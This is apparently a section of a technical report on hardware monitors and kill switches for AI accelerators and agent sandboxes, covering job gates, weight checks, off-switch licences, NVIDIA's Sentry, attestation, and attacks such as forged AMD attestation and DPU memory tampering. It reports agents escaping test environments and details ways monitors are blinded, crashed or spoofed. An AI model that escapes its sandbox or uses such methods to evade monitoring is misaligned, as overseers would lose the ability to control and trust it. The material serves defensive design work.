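Checking the job as a whole prevents an attacker from combining the inputs of one approved job with the output address of another, which could send a result to the wrong place. In a software model, El-Hadedy found that a gate that checked each write separately ran such mixed jobs, while a gate that checked whole jobs ran none. On a test board running a language model, the real gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones. El-Hadedy also proved that the circuit design releases jobs correctly for all possible inputs, so this part of the gate comes close to Anderson's standard of complete analysis.

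The gate adds about ten microseconds to each job, or 2.1 milliseconds to the 210 jobs in one pass of the language model. If a faster chip also needed 210 jobs per pass and produced a token every 10 milliseconds, the gate would add 21% to that time, unless it could check the next job while the current one was running.

The gate approves addresses and sizes, not the data stored there, so a tenant could get a job approved and then put different weights at the approved address.

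Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SILK*, address that problem for language models whose weights are in memory that an attacker might alter. They hide check bits in the least significant bits of the weights. For weights of 4 bits each, every 256 bytes carry a 36-bit check, and every 8 KB also has a 128-bit tag. As the weights arrive, the chip treats them in stages:

- Weights that pass their own check wait in a buffer.
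- Once the next 256 bytes pass too, the chip can start computing with the waiting weights.
- The results stay on the chip until the tag for the full 8 KB has passed. If it fails, the chip discards them.

The chip can therefore start work early without releasing a result based on altered weights. In simulations of the circuit with a model of half a billion parameters, the checks added 0.41% to the time needed to read all the weights. A comparable scheme that stored its checks separately added 1.95%. The hidden bits change the weights slightly, which on average made the models less than 0.4% worse at predicting text.

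SILK confirms that a model's weights are the approved ones, but it doesn't test what the model does with them. Qi and colleagues' threat model excludes malicious models that have been approved, and it also excludes denial of service. To prevent guessing, the chip locks a key after 64 failed checks, so an attacker who can corrupt memory repeatedly might use that lock to disable a model.

Together, the two designs could close much of the interpretation gap. The gate would determine which job runs, and SILK would confirm which weights the job uses, so the monitor could use a probe trained to interpret that model's activations. The chip could also hold each answer until the probe had scored it. This arrangement would suit an operator that offers a fixed list of models. If tenants write their own programs, someone would have to examine and approve each one, or the gap would remain.

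### Switching off the compute

If the monitor flags a job that is already running, the chip needs a way to stop it. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, proposes a small module inside the GPU that disables or slows the compute when it receives a signal. A trusted monitor outside the GPU makes the decision and sends the signal as a 64-byte encrypted message. The module watches data on its way to memory, recognises the message, authenticates it with a secret key and uses a counter to reject replayed messages.

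Authentication takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at 1 GHz, and the cryptographic circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Forzani verified the circuit design for two GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, but did not make a chip.

The chip keeps running if the message never arrives, so an insider could defeat the switch by blocking the message. Forzani tried to make the message hard to recognise by encoding it in the meaning of ordinary-looking sentences. Analysis showed that the sentences were statistically unusual and that the program needed to decode them also stood out, so an insider could learn to filter them out. A private wire from the monitor to the module would be harder to block, at least for someone who acts only through software.

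Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, reverses the default, so that the chip needs continual permission to run. Petrie, a co-author of the flexHEG reports, wants to stop people from using stolen or diverted chips. These may be offline and out of reach of any "off" signal. The design spreads thousands of small security blocks over the chip, and each works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and it does not let its part of the chip work.
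2. It generates a random number and sends it out with a request for permission.
3. An outside authority signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Each block also performs a small but necessary task, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. If only some of the blocks stop, the chip's results are wrong. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits, whereas one successful attack would defeat a single switch.

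Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need at most 400 million, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100 and about 0.2% of the roughly 208 billion in its successor, Blackwell. The estimate covers only the circuits, and nobody has reported building a chip with these blocks.

The requirement that checks always be invoked applies here too, because a user could try to write a program that avoids every part of the chip that a block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks control each path for data or computation.

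On a shared chip, each tenant's part would need its own licences, because withholding a licence for the whole chip would stop every tenant. The licences would also have to be much shorter. Petrie suggests that they last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down chips that are allowed to run, but an alarm might then take days to have any effect. If each of 10,000 blocks needed a new licence every second, the authority would have to sign 864 million a day for one chip. It would be simpler for the monitor to send a regular pulse over a private wire and for the tenant's cores to stop when the pulse stops. Petrie's licences could remain as a slower protection against an owner who tampers with the wire.

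| Response | When it takes effect | What it fails to stop | If the monitor goes silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the job (El-Hadedy) | Before the job starts | An approved job with different data | New jobs don't start |
| Hold the results (Qi and colleagues) | Before results leave the chip | Harm by an approved model | Results stay on the chip |
| Send an "off" signal (Forzani) | After the verdict | Anything finished before the signal | The chip carries on |
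| Require permission (Petrie) | When the allowance runs out | Anything done within the allowance | The chip stops |

### If the monitor fails

A system is "fail-open" if it keeps running when its safeguard fails and "fail-closed" if it stops. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, each with a monitor that works 99.9% of the time. On average, ten monitors will be out of order at any moment. A fail-open design lets those ten chips run unobserved, and an attacker who can crash monitors can choose which chips go unobserved and when. A fail-closed design idles the ten chips instead, which reduces capacity by 0.1%, far less than the 6.25% that a reserved cluster takes.

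The average doesn't show the worst case, in which all the monitors fail together. If an update contained a bug that crashed every monitor, a fail-closed design would stop all 10,000 chips at once. The operator can reduce this risk by installing updates on a few chips first and keeping the previous version available. Some services may still be too important to stop. A hospital that relies on a model to read scans might rather run it unmonitored for a few hours than go without results for that long.

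In a fail-closed design, a tenant who can crash a shared monitor can stop every other tenant that depends on it, so each tenant's cores should depend only on that tenant's own monitor. One of Petrie's security goals is that nobody can use the blocks to prevent legitimate use of a chip, but an authority that loses or withholds its keys would still prevent it.

A grace period is a compromise that lets approved jobs continue for a limited time after the monitor fails but prevents new ones from starting. Its length should depend on how quickly a tenant could do harm. If the monitor is meant to catch a training run that takes weeks, an hour without it adds little risk. But when the monitor checks individual answers for help with cyberattacks, a tenant could get what it wanted in the first minute, so the chip should stop releasing answers as soon as the monitor fails.

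## On the chip, in the package or on a separate card

A monitor's location partly determines how quickly it can stop a job. On the example chip, the monitor has its own cluster on the accelerator's die, the piece of silicon that holds the cores. Designers could instead put it on a second die stacked on the first, on a chiplet (a small separate die in the same package), in a sealed enclosure around the accelerator, or on the server's network card. A monitor farther from the cores shares less hardware with tenants and is easier to add to existing machines, but it can observe less of the computation.

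Petrie and Aarne discuss most of these places in their report on flexHEG, the proposed processor that would prove to outsiders how an owner has used its chips. The main adversary they consider is an owner who can open the machine. A cloud operator that distrusts only its tenants might choose a different place.

### What fits through each link

A monitor outside the die can see only what reaches it over a link, and the outer links carry less. Petrie and Aarne give figures for NVIDIA's H100, with rough estimates of how much computing power it would take to encrypt each link:

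| Link | Capacity (GB/s) | Computing power needed to encrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| To external memory | About 3,000 | About 11% |
| To other GPUs (NVLink) | 900 | About 3% |
| To the host and network (PCIe) | 128 | About 0.5% |

A monitor on a separate card connected by PCIe could receive at most about 4% of the data that passes between the H100 and its memory, so it couldn't follow every memory access. But it could run small probes. If the example chip had the same PCIe link, reading the activations for probes on all 80 layers would normally take 16 GB a second, an eighth of the link's bandwidth. A burst of 66 GB a second would take half of the bandwidth, which the tenants need too. Copying all 64 GB of the chip's memory would take half a second, and by then the chip would have overwritten many of the activations.

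Encryption overhead matters when an attacker can reach the wires. If only the die is protected, the chip has to encrypt everything it sends to memory, but if the protected area includes the memory, it needs to encrypt only its links to the outside. Petrie and Aarne note that dedicated circuits might handle the encryption more efficiently.

### A processor on the die

Designers can connect a monitor on the die to the command queues, the memory controllers and even the cores, so that it can stop one tenant's clusters and leave the others running. Petrie and Aarne see two further advantages when the monitor must guard against the chip's owner. Signals that stay on the die are hard to falsify, and nobody can divert chips before the monitor is added, because the same masks print the monitor and the accelerator.

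A monitor on the accelerator chip shares the chip's power, heat and internal links with the tenants, and the same factory makes both the monitor and the accelerator. Spreading the monitor's circuits throughout the chip would make them harder for an owner to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping them in separate blocks whose designs the maker publishes.

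The long wait is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to add such hardware to all the leading accelerators, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the transition would end between early 2029 and early 2033, although the report's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. The estimate for adding the hardware is a guess, since NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules. The estimate for older chips comes from the research institute Epoch AI and would be longer if growth in computing power slowed.

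Reprogramming a management processor already on the die would be faster for the vendor, but auditors would find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to check than a dedicated, open processor. On chips without suitable protection, an owner might also bypass the signature check at start-up by disturbing the supply voltage at the right moment.

### Stacked dies and chiplets

*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes stacking a safety die on the AI chip in devices such as cars, drones and medical equipment. The design is meant to protect the device's AI from outsiders who might, for instance, feed it false sensor readings or hide instructions in an image.

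Vertical wires and tiny solder joints would connect the two dies at many points, so the safety die could read the temperature, power and activity of small areas of the main chip. If an area became unusually busy, the safety die would treat this as a possible attack. Kurshan and colleagues suggest that an attack hidden in an image might cause a spike in activity in the part of the chip that processes images. The safety die would also run backup models, which could take over if the main model appeared compromised.

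This approach would be less informative on a shared GPU, where any core may run any part of any tenant's model. A busy area might only mean that a tenant had started a new job. Backup models make sense for a car, which has to keep driving, but an operator has no safe substitute for a program that a tenant wrote. Kurshan and colleagues also want the safety die to keep learning about new attacks, partly from cloud systems. That would give attackers another way in. It would also make it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor can be analysed completely.

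Cooling would be harder too. According to Petrie and Aarne, a data-centre chip can give off up to 1,200 watts. A monitor die on top of the chip would sit between the cores and the cooler, so a tenant who heated the cores would also heat the monitor.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked dies, and Petrie and Aarne reported in 2025 that its leading makers were trying to add processors to these stacks. A monitor in the stack could take snapshots of a tenant's data and recheck a random sample of the accelerator's calculations. Like a tap at the memory controllers, it would miss values that stay on the main die. The same design might work with accelerators from several companies, since they all use this kind of memory.

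A chiplet beside the main die avoids some of the cooling problem and could be made in a different factory, which would help against a dishonest manufacturer. Designers could put it on the path to memory, where it can block any access but has to handle thousands of gigabytes a second with almost no delay. A chiplet off that path needs far less capacity, but it receives only the data that the main die passes on, so a main die altered at the factory could send it false copies.

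As a further protection against dishonest manufacturers, Petrie and Aarne suggest having three processors from different manufacturers run the same checks and letting the majority decide. No single manufacturer could then approve forbidden work or block permitted work.

### A sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's preferred design puts a checking component called an interlock on the only path for data into and out of the accelerator. An enclosure surrounds both so an owner can't connect a wire that bypasses the interlock, and the enclosure may also detect attempts to open it. The interlock can refuse or delay any transfer. It doesn't rely on knowledge of the accelerator's internals, so it can work with a new chip whose maker keeps them secret.

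The interlock is good at showing how many accelerators are working together. A single accelerator in a huge training run may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications, but the traffic between accelerators reveals the scale of the job. Interpreting the data is harder, because a tenant that writes its own code could encrypt the data before sending it and decrypt it on the cores. The interlock would then receive only random-looking numbers unless it also read the accelerator's memory.

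The enclosure could contain one chip, a server tray, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit tightly around each chip, but they are harder to maintain if nobody may open them. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with 8 has a 34% chance of at least one failure, and one with 72 has a 97.5% chance. Designers could include spare accelerators, but this is harder when the accelerators form a grid, as Google's do, because one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

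Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device. If an operator's tenants work remotely, this hardly matters, and an interlock in an ordinary locked server room could provide much of the same protection.

### A network card

Operators can replace a server's network card without changing the accelerator. Modern cards have their own processors and can encrypt traffic as it passes. Amazon's Nitro system already relies on such a card to isolate customers' virtual machines. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with processors general enough to run security and storage software for the server.

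The card can observe and block traffic to other servers, but traffic between GPUs in the same machine may go over NVLink and bypass it. The card may also be able to read the accelerator's memory by DMA, without relying on the tenant's program. Petrie and Aarne warn that these reads pass through several other components, and a sophisticated attacker might make one of them return false data.

Another device could plug into a spare PCIe slot or replace the module that operators use to manage the server remotely. That module can already measure power use and is easy to swap. But it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings, and it could not directly block a transfer.

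| Place | What it can observe | What it can cut off | Attackers it shares hardware with | Existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator's die | Jobs, memory and, with extra wiring, values inside the cores | One tenant's cores, jobs or transfers | Tenants and AI models, through links, power and heat; the manufacturer made both parts | Only through new firmware for an existing core |
| Stacked die | Activity and temperature, or stored data if it is in a memory stack | Whatever the main die lets it control; a memory stack could withhold data | Tenants, through power and heat; possibly the same manufacturer | No |
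| Chiplet | Traffic that passes through it or that the main die copies to it | Traffic that passes through it | Tenants, through the package's power and heat | No |
| Processor in an enclosure | Data entering and leaving; possibly memory | All traffic to and from the accelerator | Tenants, through shared links; the owner is outside the enclosure | Possibly, as a retrofit |
| Network card or DPU | Network traffic; possibly host and accelerator memory | Network connections | Tenants, through the PCIe link; insiders, through the management network | Yes, if the server accepts the card |

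A monitor in the package or on a separate card is easier to fit than one on the chip, but also easier to remove. An owner could buy accelerators before anyone added the monitor, or take the card out afterwards. If the design has to work against owners who want to avoid monitoring, the accelerator must therefore be built so that it doesn't run without its monitor. An operator that controls its own machine rooms can install the cards itself.

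### OpenShell on the host, Sentry on the card

NVIDIA has chosen the card for a commercial product, the Open Agent Safety Platform, which it announced on 28 September 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Several AI companies had by then reported that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) had escaped their test environments. The platform's two main parts are OpenShell, which runs on the host, and Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4 DPU. The platform is designed to confine agents, not to police tenants who program a GPU directly.

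According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page, each agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits its access to files and networks. The limits still apply when the agent runs code it has just written. A supervisor program outside the agent's workload checks each network request against the operator's policy. Suppose an agent may read a customer database but not change it. A request then goes through roughly these steps:

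1. The agent asks to read a record, using a stand-in for the database password.
2. The supervisor checks that the policy allows this kind of request to this service.
3. It replaces the stand-in with the real password, which the agent never sees.
4. The database returns the record.
5. If the agent then tries to change the record, the supervisor refuses, even though both requests use the same interface.

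Operators can also use a "policy prover" to check whether a set of permissions stays within limits they have defined. If it doesn't, the tool gives an example of an action that would exceed the limits. This check brings the policy closer to Anderson's standard of complete analysis, but the proof covers only the permissions the operator has modelled, not the supervisor's own code or the operating system beneath it.

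OpenShell is open-source software, and according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, developers can extend it to Arm and Intel systems. Sentry needs supported hardware, so an operator with older servers could adopt the software restrictions but not the separate watchdog.

Sentry is meant to keep working if an agent breaks out of OpenShell and takes over the host. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a server in which agents run on NVIDIA's Vera processors and the only path to the AI model runs through a BlueField-4 card, where a gateway inspects traffic in both directions. An escaped agent would still have to go through the card to reach the model, so Sentry could cut it off.

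Sentry also inspects the host's memory using a program called Argus, which NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes as examining selected pieces of memory at the hardware level. Argus can show, for example, whether an agent's runtime environment has changed. NVIDIA says that Argus takes information only from kernel structures, the operating system's own records. This limits how much private data it collects, but an attacker who controlled the operating system might falsify those records. The gateway doesn't have this weakness, because it reads the messages themselves.

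### What the speed claim covers

NVIDIA says that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, and the published evidence for this comes from NVIDIA itself. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* attributes the figure to the company and notes that Sentry enforces boundaries set in advance and may not prevent every kind of harmful behaviour. Help Net Security quotes the chief executive of Scale AI, which uses the design, but the quote is a customer's praise rather than a measurement. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect unwanted behaviour, and notes that NVIDIA supplies both the machines and the hardware that monitors them.

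The speed also depends on when timing starts. Sentry can detect a request to a forbidden address immediately, and if the gateway holds the request while checking it, no data gets out. Sentry may take much longer to detect that an agent is using permitted tools for a harmful purpose. It can use other AI models to look for changes in the agent's behaviour, but, like the probes for Gemini, these models can miss harmful behaviour and raise false alarms.

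If the traffic continues during the check, a few milliseconds can matter. NVIDIA says BlueField-4 can enforce network policies at up to 800 gigabits a second. At that rate, 500 megabytes could leave in five milliseconds. An agent would rarely have the whole link, but it would need to send only a few bytes to leak a password. A useful independent test would measure the time from the first forbidden action to the last byte that gets out, under heavy network load.

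Sentry monitors an agent's traffic, not the computation inside the GPU. It can read the agent's requests to a model and the model's answers, but not the model's activations. A tenant training a forbidden model may send no agent requests. Someone could also corrupt the model's weights without changing the form of its messages, and Sentry would then have to detect the damage from the answers.

Watching the traffic still has an advantage for agents. The model has to understand an agent's requests, so the agent can't simply encrypt them with a secret key, as a tenant could with data for its own program. The messages are also much easier to interpret than activations whose layout is unknown. Sentry is a reasonable defense against an AI model that tries to leave its sandbox, but it does not replace a monitor on the accelerator.

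### When someone takes over the card

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack by someone who controls this kind of card. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA and says that such an attack could affect a model without ordinary security tools detecting it. A CNN report carried by Scripps News gives more detail.

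The attacker needs to be on a network that can reach either a DPU or a baseboard management controller (BMC), the small computer that lets staff manage a server remotely, and certain security settings must be off. The attacker can then use the DPU to read and change the machine's memory, including a model's weights. Eclypsium said this takes less than a minute. In its demonstrations, one altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another's advice to a user with chest pain was to stay at home.

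An NVIDIA spokesperson called the scenarios hypothetical and said they contained nothing the industry didn't already know. The spokesperson added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, said the attacks were basically the same as other DMA attacks and that he saw no reason to doubt the results.

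Eclypsium sells protection for AI hardware, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this risk. The experts' review makes the findings more credible, although reviewing an attack is not the same as reproducing it. CNN's report does not describe an attack on Sentry or estimate how many data centres have the unsafe settings.

Management controllers have had serious flaws. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post for the security company runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source firmware for these controllers, that let attackers bypass the login or gain extra privileges. These flaws count against putting a safety monitor on the server-management module, however easy the module is to replace.

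Keeping the monitor on the host is not a safe alternative. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw that let attackers crash an NVIDIA program that reports on GPUs without logging in. Hundreds of servers were exposed. Moving the monitor to a separate card takes it off the host, but an attacker may still reach the card over the network.

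### Giving the monitor less access

A separate monitor with wide access is itself a target. If the card can read all of a machine's memory, an attacker who takes over the card can too. If the card can also write to that memory, the attacker can change models and silence alarms.

Blocking all of the card's access to memory would stop Eclypsium's attack, but it would also disable any monitor that has to read memory. The IOMMU, which filters devices' memory requests, can allow reads but not writes. It is harder to decide whether the host or the card should control the IOMMU's rules. If the host controls them, an agent that has taken over the host can block the monitor's reads. If the card controls them, an attacker on the card can grant itself more access. The boot code could instead lock the rules before either side starts, as with the filters on the example chip.

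The monitor could also be split up. A gateway that checks only traffic doesn't need access to memory, so it could run on a different processor from the program that reads memory, which doesn't need to accept network connections. On the example chip, the program that reads memory could have read-only access to the 3 GB where the chip stores unread activations, less than 5% of the 64 GB. An attacker who took over that program could spy on some of the tenants' work and suppress alarms, but could not change any tenant's model.

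## Proof that the right monitor is running

An attacker who suppresses a monitor's alarms can also send routine reports that nothing is wrong. To someone outside the machine room, a chip whose monitor has found nothing looks the same as a chip on which someone has replaced the monitor. Several parties may need to tell the two apart. A regulator may have only an operator's promise to monitor large training runs, one tenant may want to know that another tenant's jobs are being monitored, and an operator's head office may not trust the staff at a distant data centre.

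Evidence that the right monitor is running has to come from outside the host, because an insider who controls the host's software can make any status page show a healthy monitor. With attestation, the chip signs a statement of which firmware it has loaded, using a key that the host never holds.

### From the device key to the verdict

Engineers call the party that checks the statement the verifier. On the example chip, the procedure could work like this:

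1. *Key.* During manufacture, the chip generates or receives a secret that never leaves it, and derives a private signing key from that secret. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. *Measurement.* At start-up, each stage of the firmware hashes the next stage before running it, and adds the hash to a register that software cannot overwrite.
3. *Challenge.* The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
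4. *Reply.* The chip signs the random number together with the contents of the register.
5. *Check.* The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurements with a list of values it has approved.

Checking the monitor's hash against the verifier's list can expose a weakened monitor that a thief signed with the vendor's stolen key. Secure boot would accept that monitor because its signature is valid, but its hash would not be on the list.

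The register in the second step starts at zero. When a stage with hash *h* is about to run, the chip replaces the register's value *r* with:

H(*r* ‖ *h*)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Suppose an attacker alters the second of three stages. The first stage adds the altered stage's hash to the register before that stage runs. The altered stage can then add any values, but nobody can feasibly find values that bring the register back to the approved result.

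Real formats differ, but a report on a safety monitor would need roughly seven fields, signed with the chip's private key *k*:

Sign(*k*; *N* ‖ *i* ‖ *r* ‖ *c* ‖ *v* ‖ *d* ‖ *p*)

| Field | Content | Attack it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | The verifier's random number | Replaying a report from before someone replaced the monitor |
| *i* | The chip's identity | Answering for one chip with another chip's report |
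| *r* | The register of firmware hashes | Loading an altered program |
| *c* | A hash of the probe weights, thresholds and filter rules | Leaving the program intact but blinding it |
| *v* | The firmware's security version | Going back to an old, signed version with a known flaw |
| *d* | The debug state | Changing the monitor in memory through a debug port |
| *p* | A public key that the monitor creates at start-up | Using an honest chip's report to vouch for messages from a dishonest one |

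The last field, the public key *p*, matters because the monitor keeps sending messages after the check. Without *p*, a dishonest chip could forward the challenge to an honest one, return the honest chip's reply and then send false "no alarm" messages. If the report includes *p*, each later message must be signed with the matching private key, which only the honest chip's monitor has.

The signed report format for AMD's server processors has room for both *N* and *p*. According to *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, a guide to AMD's protection for virtual machines, the requester can add 64 bytes of its own data, which is enough for a 256-bit random number and a 256-bit hash of the monitor's key.

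AMD's processor also derives the signing key from its firmware version and a secret seed in the hardware, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* explains. Old firmware therefore has a different key from new firmware and can't pass as newer just by reporting a higher version number.

### What a valid report leaves unproved

A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded certain code, but not that the code is sound. A probe that misses many disguised attacks, as Google's did, would still pass attestation. Publishing the source code helps if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets the same file and so the same hash. Reviewers' findings about the source then apply to the program on the chip. Weights are harder to review because they are only numbers, and publishing them would help tenants evade the probe. The verifier might have to test them in private on examples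 that tenants have never seen.

Like secure boot, the attestation report covers only the moment of loading, so the measurements in the register don't change if a tenant later takes over the monitor. A new random number shows that the signature is recent, but the signed measurements still date from the last restart.

Frequent challenges can at least reveal a monitor that has stopped. The monitor would sign each reply itself and include the number of jobs it had checked since its previous reply. If the challenges come at random times, once a minute on average, the chance that an outage of *t* minutes goes unnoticed is *e*^(−*t*). That is 0.7% for five minutes but 85% for ten seconds, so the verifier would miss most short outages. With 10,000 chips, it would have to check about 167 replies a second, which is not much work.

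Challenges can't expose a monitor that an attacker controls, because the attacker can answer them with the monitor's key. Detecting this requires measuring the program again while it runs. *Full Trust Alchemist* presents a prototype that does this for virtual machines under SEV-SNP. The prototype collects evidence through hooks in the Linux kernel at several stages of a virtual machine's life, and each verifier can choose a policy for the evidence it needs. The measured overhead is low. But the kernel that gathers the evidence is inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who controlled that kernel could probably falsify the evidence.

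A separate circuit that rehashed the monitor's memory would be harder to spoof. If it hashed one byte per clock cycle at 1 GHz, it could check 640 KB of program and weights in about 0.7 milliseconds. It could not check data that the monitor has to keep changing, because no approved hash exists for that data.

Proof that the right monitor is running does not establish that it sees the relevant data. The field *c* can show that the filters let the monitor read tenant A's memory, but not that A stores its activations in the usual arrangement. If the operator runs only approved models, the report could include a hash of the weights in use. The verifier could also compare the number of multiplications recorded by hardware counters with the number in the jobs that the monitor checked. If the counters recorded 10^20 in a day and the checked jobs account for only 7 × 10^19, the monitor did not check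 30% of the work.

The verifier could check more directly by renting some cores like any other tenant and running harmless jobs that ought to raise an alarm. A monitor that skipped half of all jobs would flag ten of these test jobs in a row only about once in a thousand tries. The check fails if the operator can recognise the verifier's jobs and treat them differently.

The hardest gap to close is that an unmonitored chip may exist elsewhere, since one chip's report cannot reveal another chip. Encrypting the links between accelerators, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, could show which chips take part in a training run and limit how many may connect. In flexHEG, the processors that check the chips would authenticate one another. According to Petrie and colleagues, these processors could then combine their measurements into a single claim about training compute across many chips.

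Chips could also prove roughly where they are. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within one millisecond is at most about 100 km away. This would show that a known chip hasn't moved far, but finding unknown chips requires a register that starts at the factory. Such a register is conceivable because O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. They also cite evidence that large numbers of AI chips have reached countries under US export controls, which suggests that current tracking is poor.

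### What today's accelerators attest

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the H100 onward can sign a report that covers their firmware and some of their settings. In confidential mode, the tenant's protected virtual machine requests the report through the driver. The tenant can check the report with NVIDIA's software or send it to NVIDIA's online service, and both use reference values from NVIDIA.

A third party such as a regulator could also check the report if it chose the random number and the tenant passed on the reply. The operator also depends on the tenant to pass on the reply. The report covers NVIDIA's firmware but not the program the tenant runs on the cores, so it doesn't show what a job does or whether anything is monitoring it.

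Google has added similar protection to its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). In a November 2026 press release, AMD, whose processors run the host, describes the TPU 8tx as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. The system verifies an accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. This keeps a customer's data away from a counterfeit or badly configured accelerator. The same kind of check could cover a safety monitor if the monitor's hash were part of the configuration.

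Most of the accelerators Wang and colleagues surveyed lack attestation. Where it exists, a customer often has to trust the main processor's report as well as the accelerator's. The TPU 8tx relies partly on AMD's SEV in the host, and researchers have recently forged the reports that AMD's SEV-SNP produces.

### Forged reports from AMD servers

Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed several such attacks in 2026, all on AMD's EPYC server processors rather than on accelerators. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that lets someone who controls the host's software read and write a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack works every time and requires neither physical access nor any code inside the victim's machine, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with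 'Fabricked'*).

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw at 5.9 out of 10, a moderate score that reflects the attacker's need for administrator rights. A tenant attacking a neighbour would not normally have those rights, but an operator trying to deceive a regulator already has them.

The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, and published its bulletin in April 2026. The bulletin gives the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept in a report for each processor series, such as 5 for the EPYC 9005 series. Operators therefore need to raise the verifier's minimum as well as install the fix, because otherwise the verifier will still accept reports from machines that can forge them.

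XCA's *Mior* (2026), a page by the ETH Zurich researchers, describes a second software-only attack with the same consequences, so fixing the first flaw did not end the problem. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), as well as an attached device such as a graphics card. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers read and altered a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts.

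The tests used a single EPYC 9135, and the researchers think two earlier generations may also be affected. They had to modify the server's BIOS first, but AMD treats the BIOS as untrusted in its threat model, so SEV-SNP should have withstood the attack. AMD dates its first firmware fix 12 August 2026 and plans to give server makers another in December. Customers have to get the update from their server's manufacturer.

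XCA also describes BreakFAST, which forged attestation on two generations of EPYC with software access alone. Repeated failures of this kind suggest that the fault lies partly in the design of SEV-SNP, which relies on a processor to protect customers from the firmware that configures it. The researchers keep finding settings that the firmware can misuse.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed from EPYC Milan, an older processor generation. Anyone who has the seed can derive the signing key for any firmware version and forge a report that shows the latest fixes. This attack may have the longest-lasting consequence, because a later update can't make a leaked seed secret again. A verifier that suspected a leak would have to stop trusting that chip.

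### Physical attacks on server memory

Other researchers have undermined the same protections by attaching a small circuit board, called an interposer, to a server's memory. In the table, the cost of Battering RAM comes from TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. The details of TEE.fail come from Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) and The Hacker News (2025), and those of DDRop come from SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

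| Attack | Access needed | Cost of the board | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | The motherboard, and privileged software | Under $50 | Exposes and alters protected data on servers with older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | The memory slot, and control of the operating system's kernel | Under $1,000 | Extracts keys, including those that sign attestation reports, on servers with current DDR5 memory |
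| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access, and control of the server's software | Under $200 | Full control of protected machines and forged attestation on Intel's TDX; more limited effects on SEV-SNP |

TEE.fail has the widest consequences because an attacker who opens one server and takes its attestation key can then sign reports for any other machine, even one with no protection. The researchers took keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks classed as fully up to date. These keys belong to the main processor, but SecurityWeek reports that they can also compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing on GPUs. The researchers ran GPU work outside the protected area and still passed attestation.

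A verifier should therefore require a report signed by the accelerator itself, not the host, for any monitor running on the accelerator. The report should include the monitor's key *p*, so that stolen host keys don't help an attacker fake the monitor's messages.

The vendors have mostly declined to mitigate these attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. It gives the Battering RAM researchers the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel and AMD also put DDRop outside their threat models, and SC Media reports that no simple software patch is possible.

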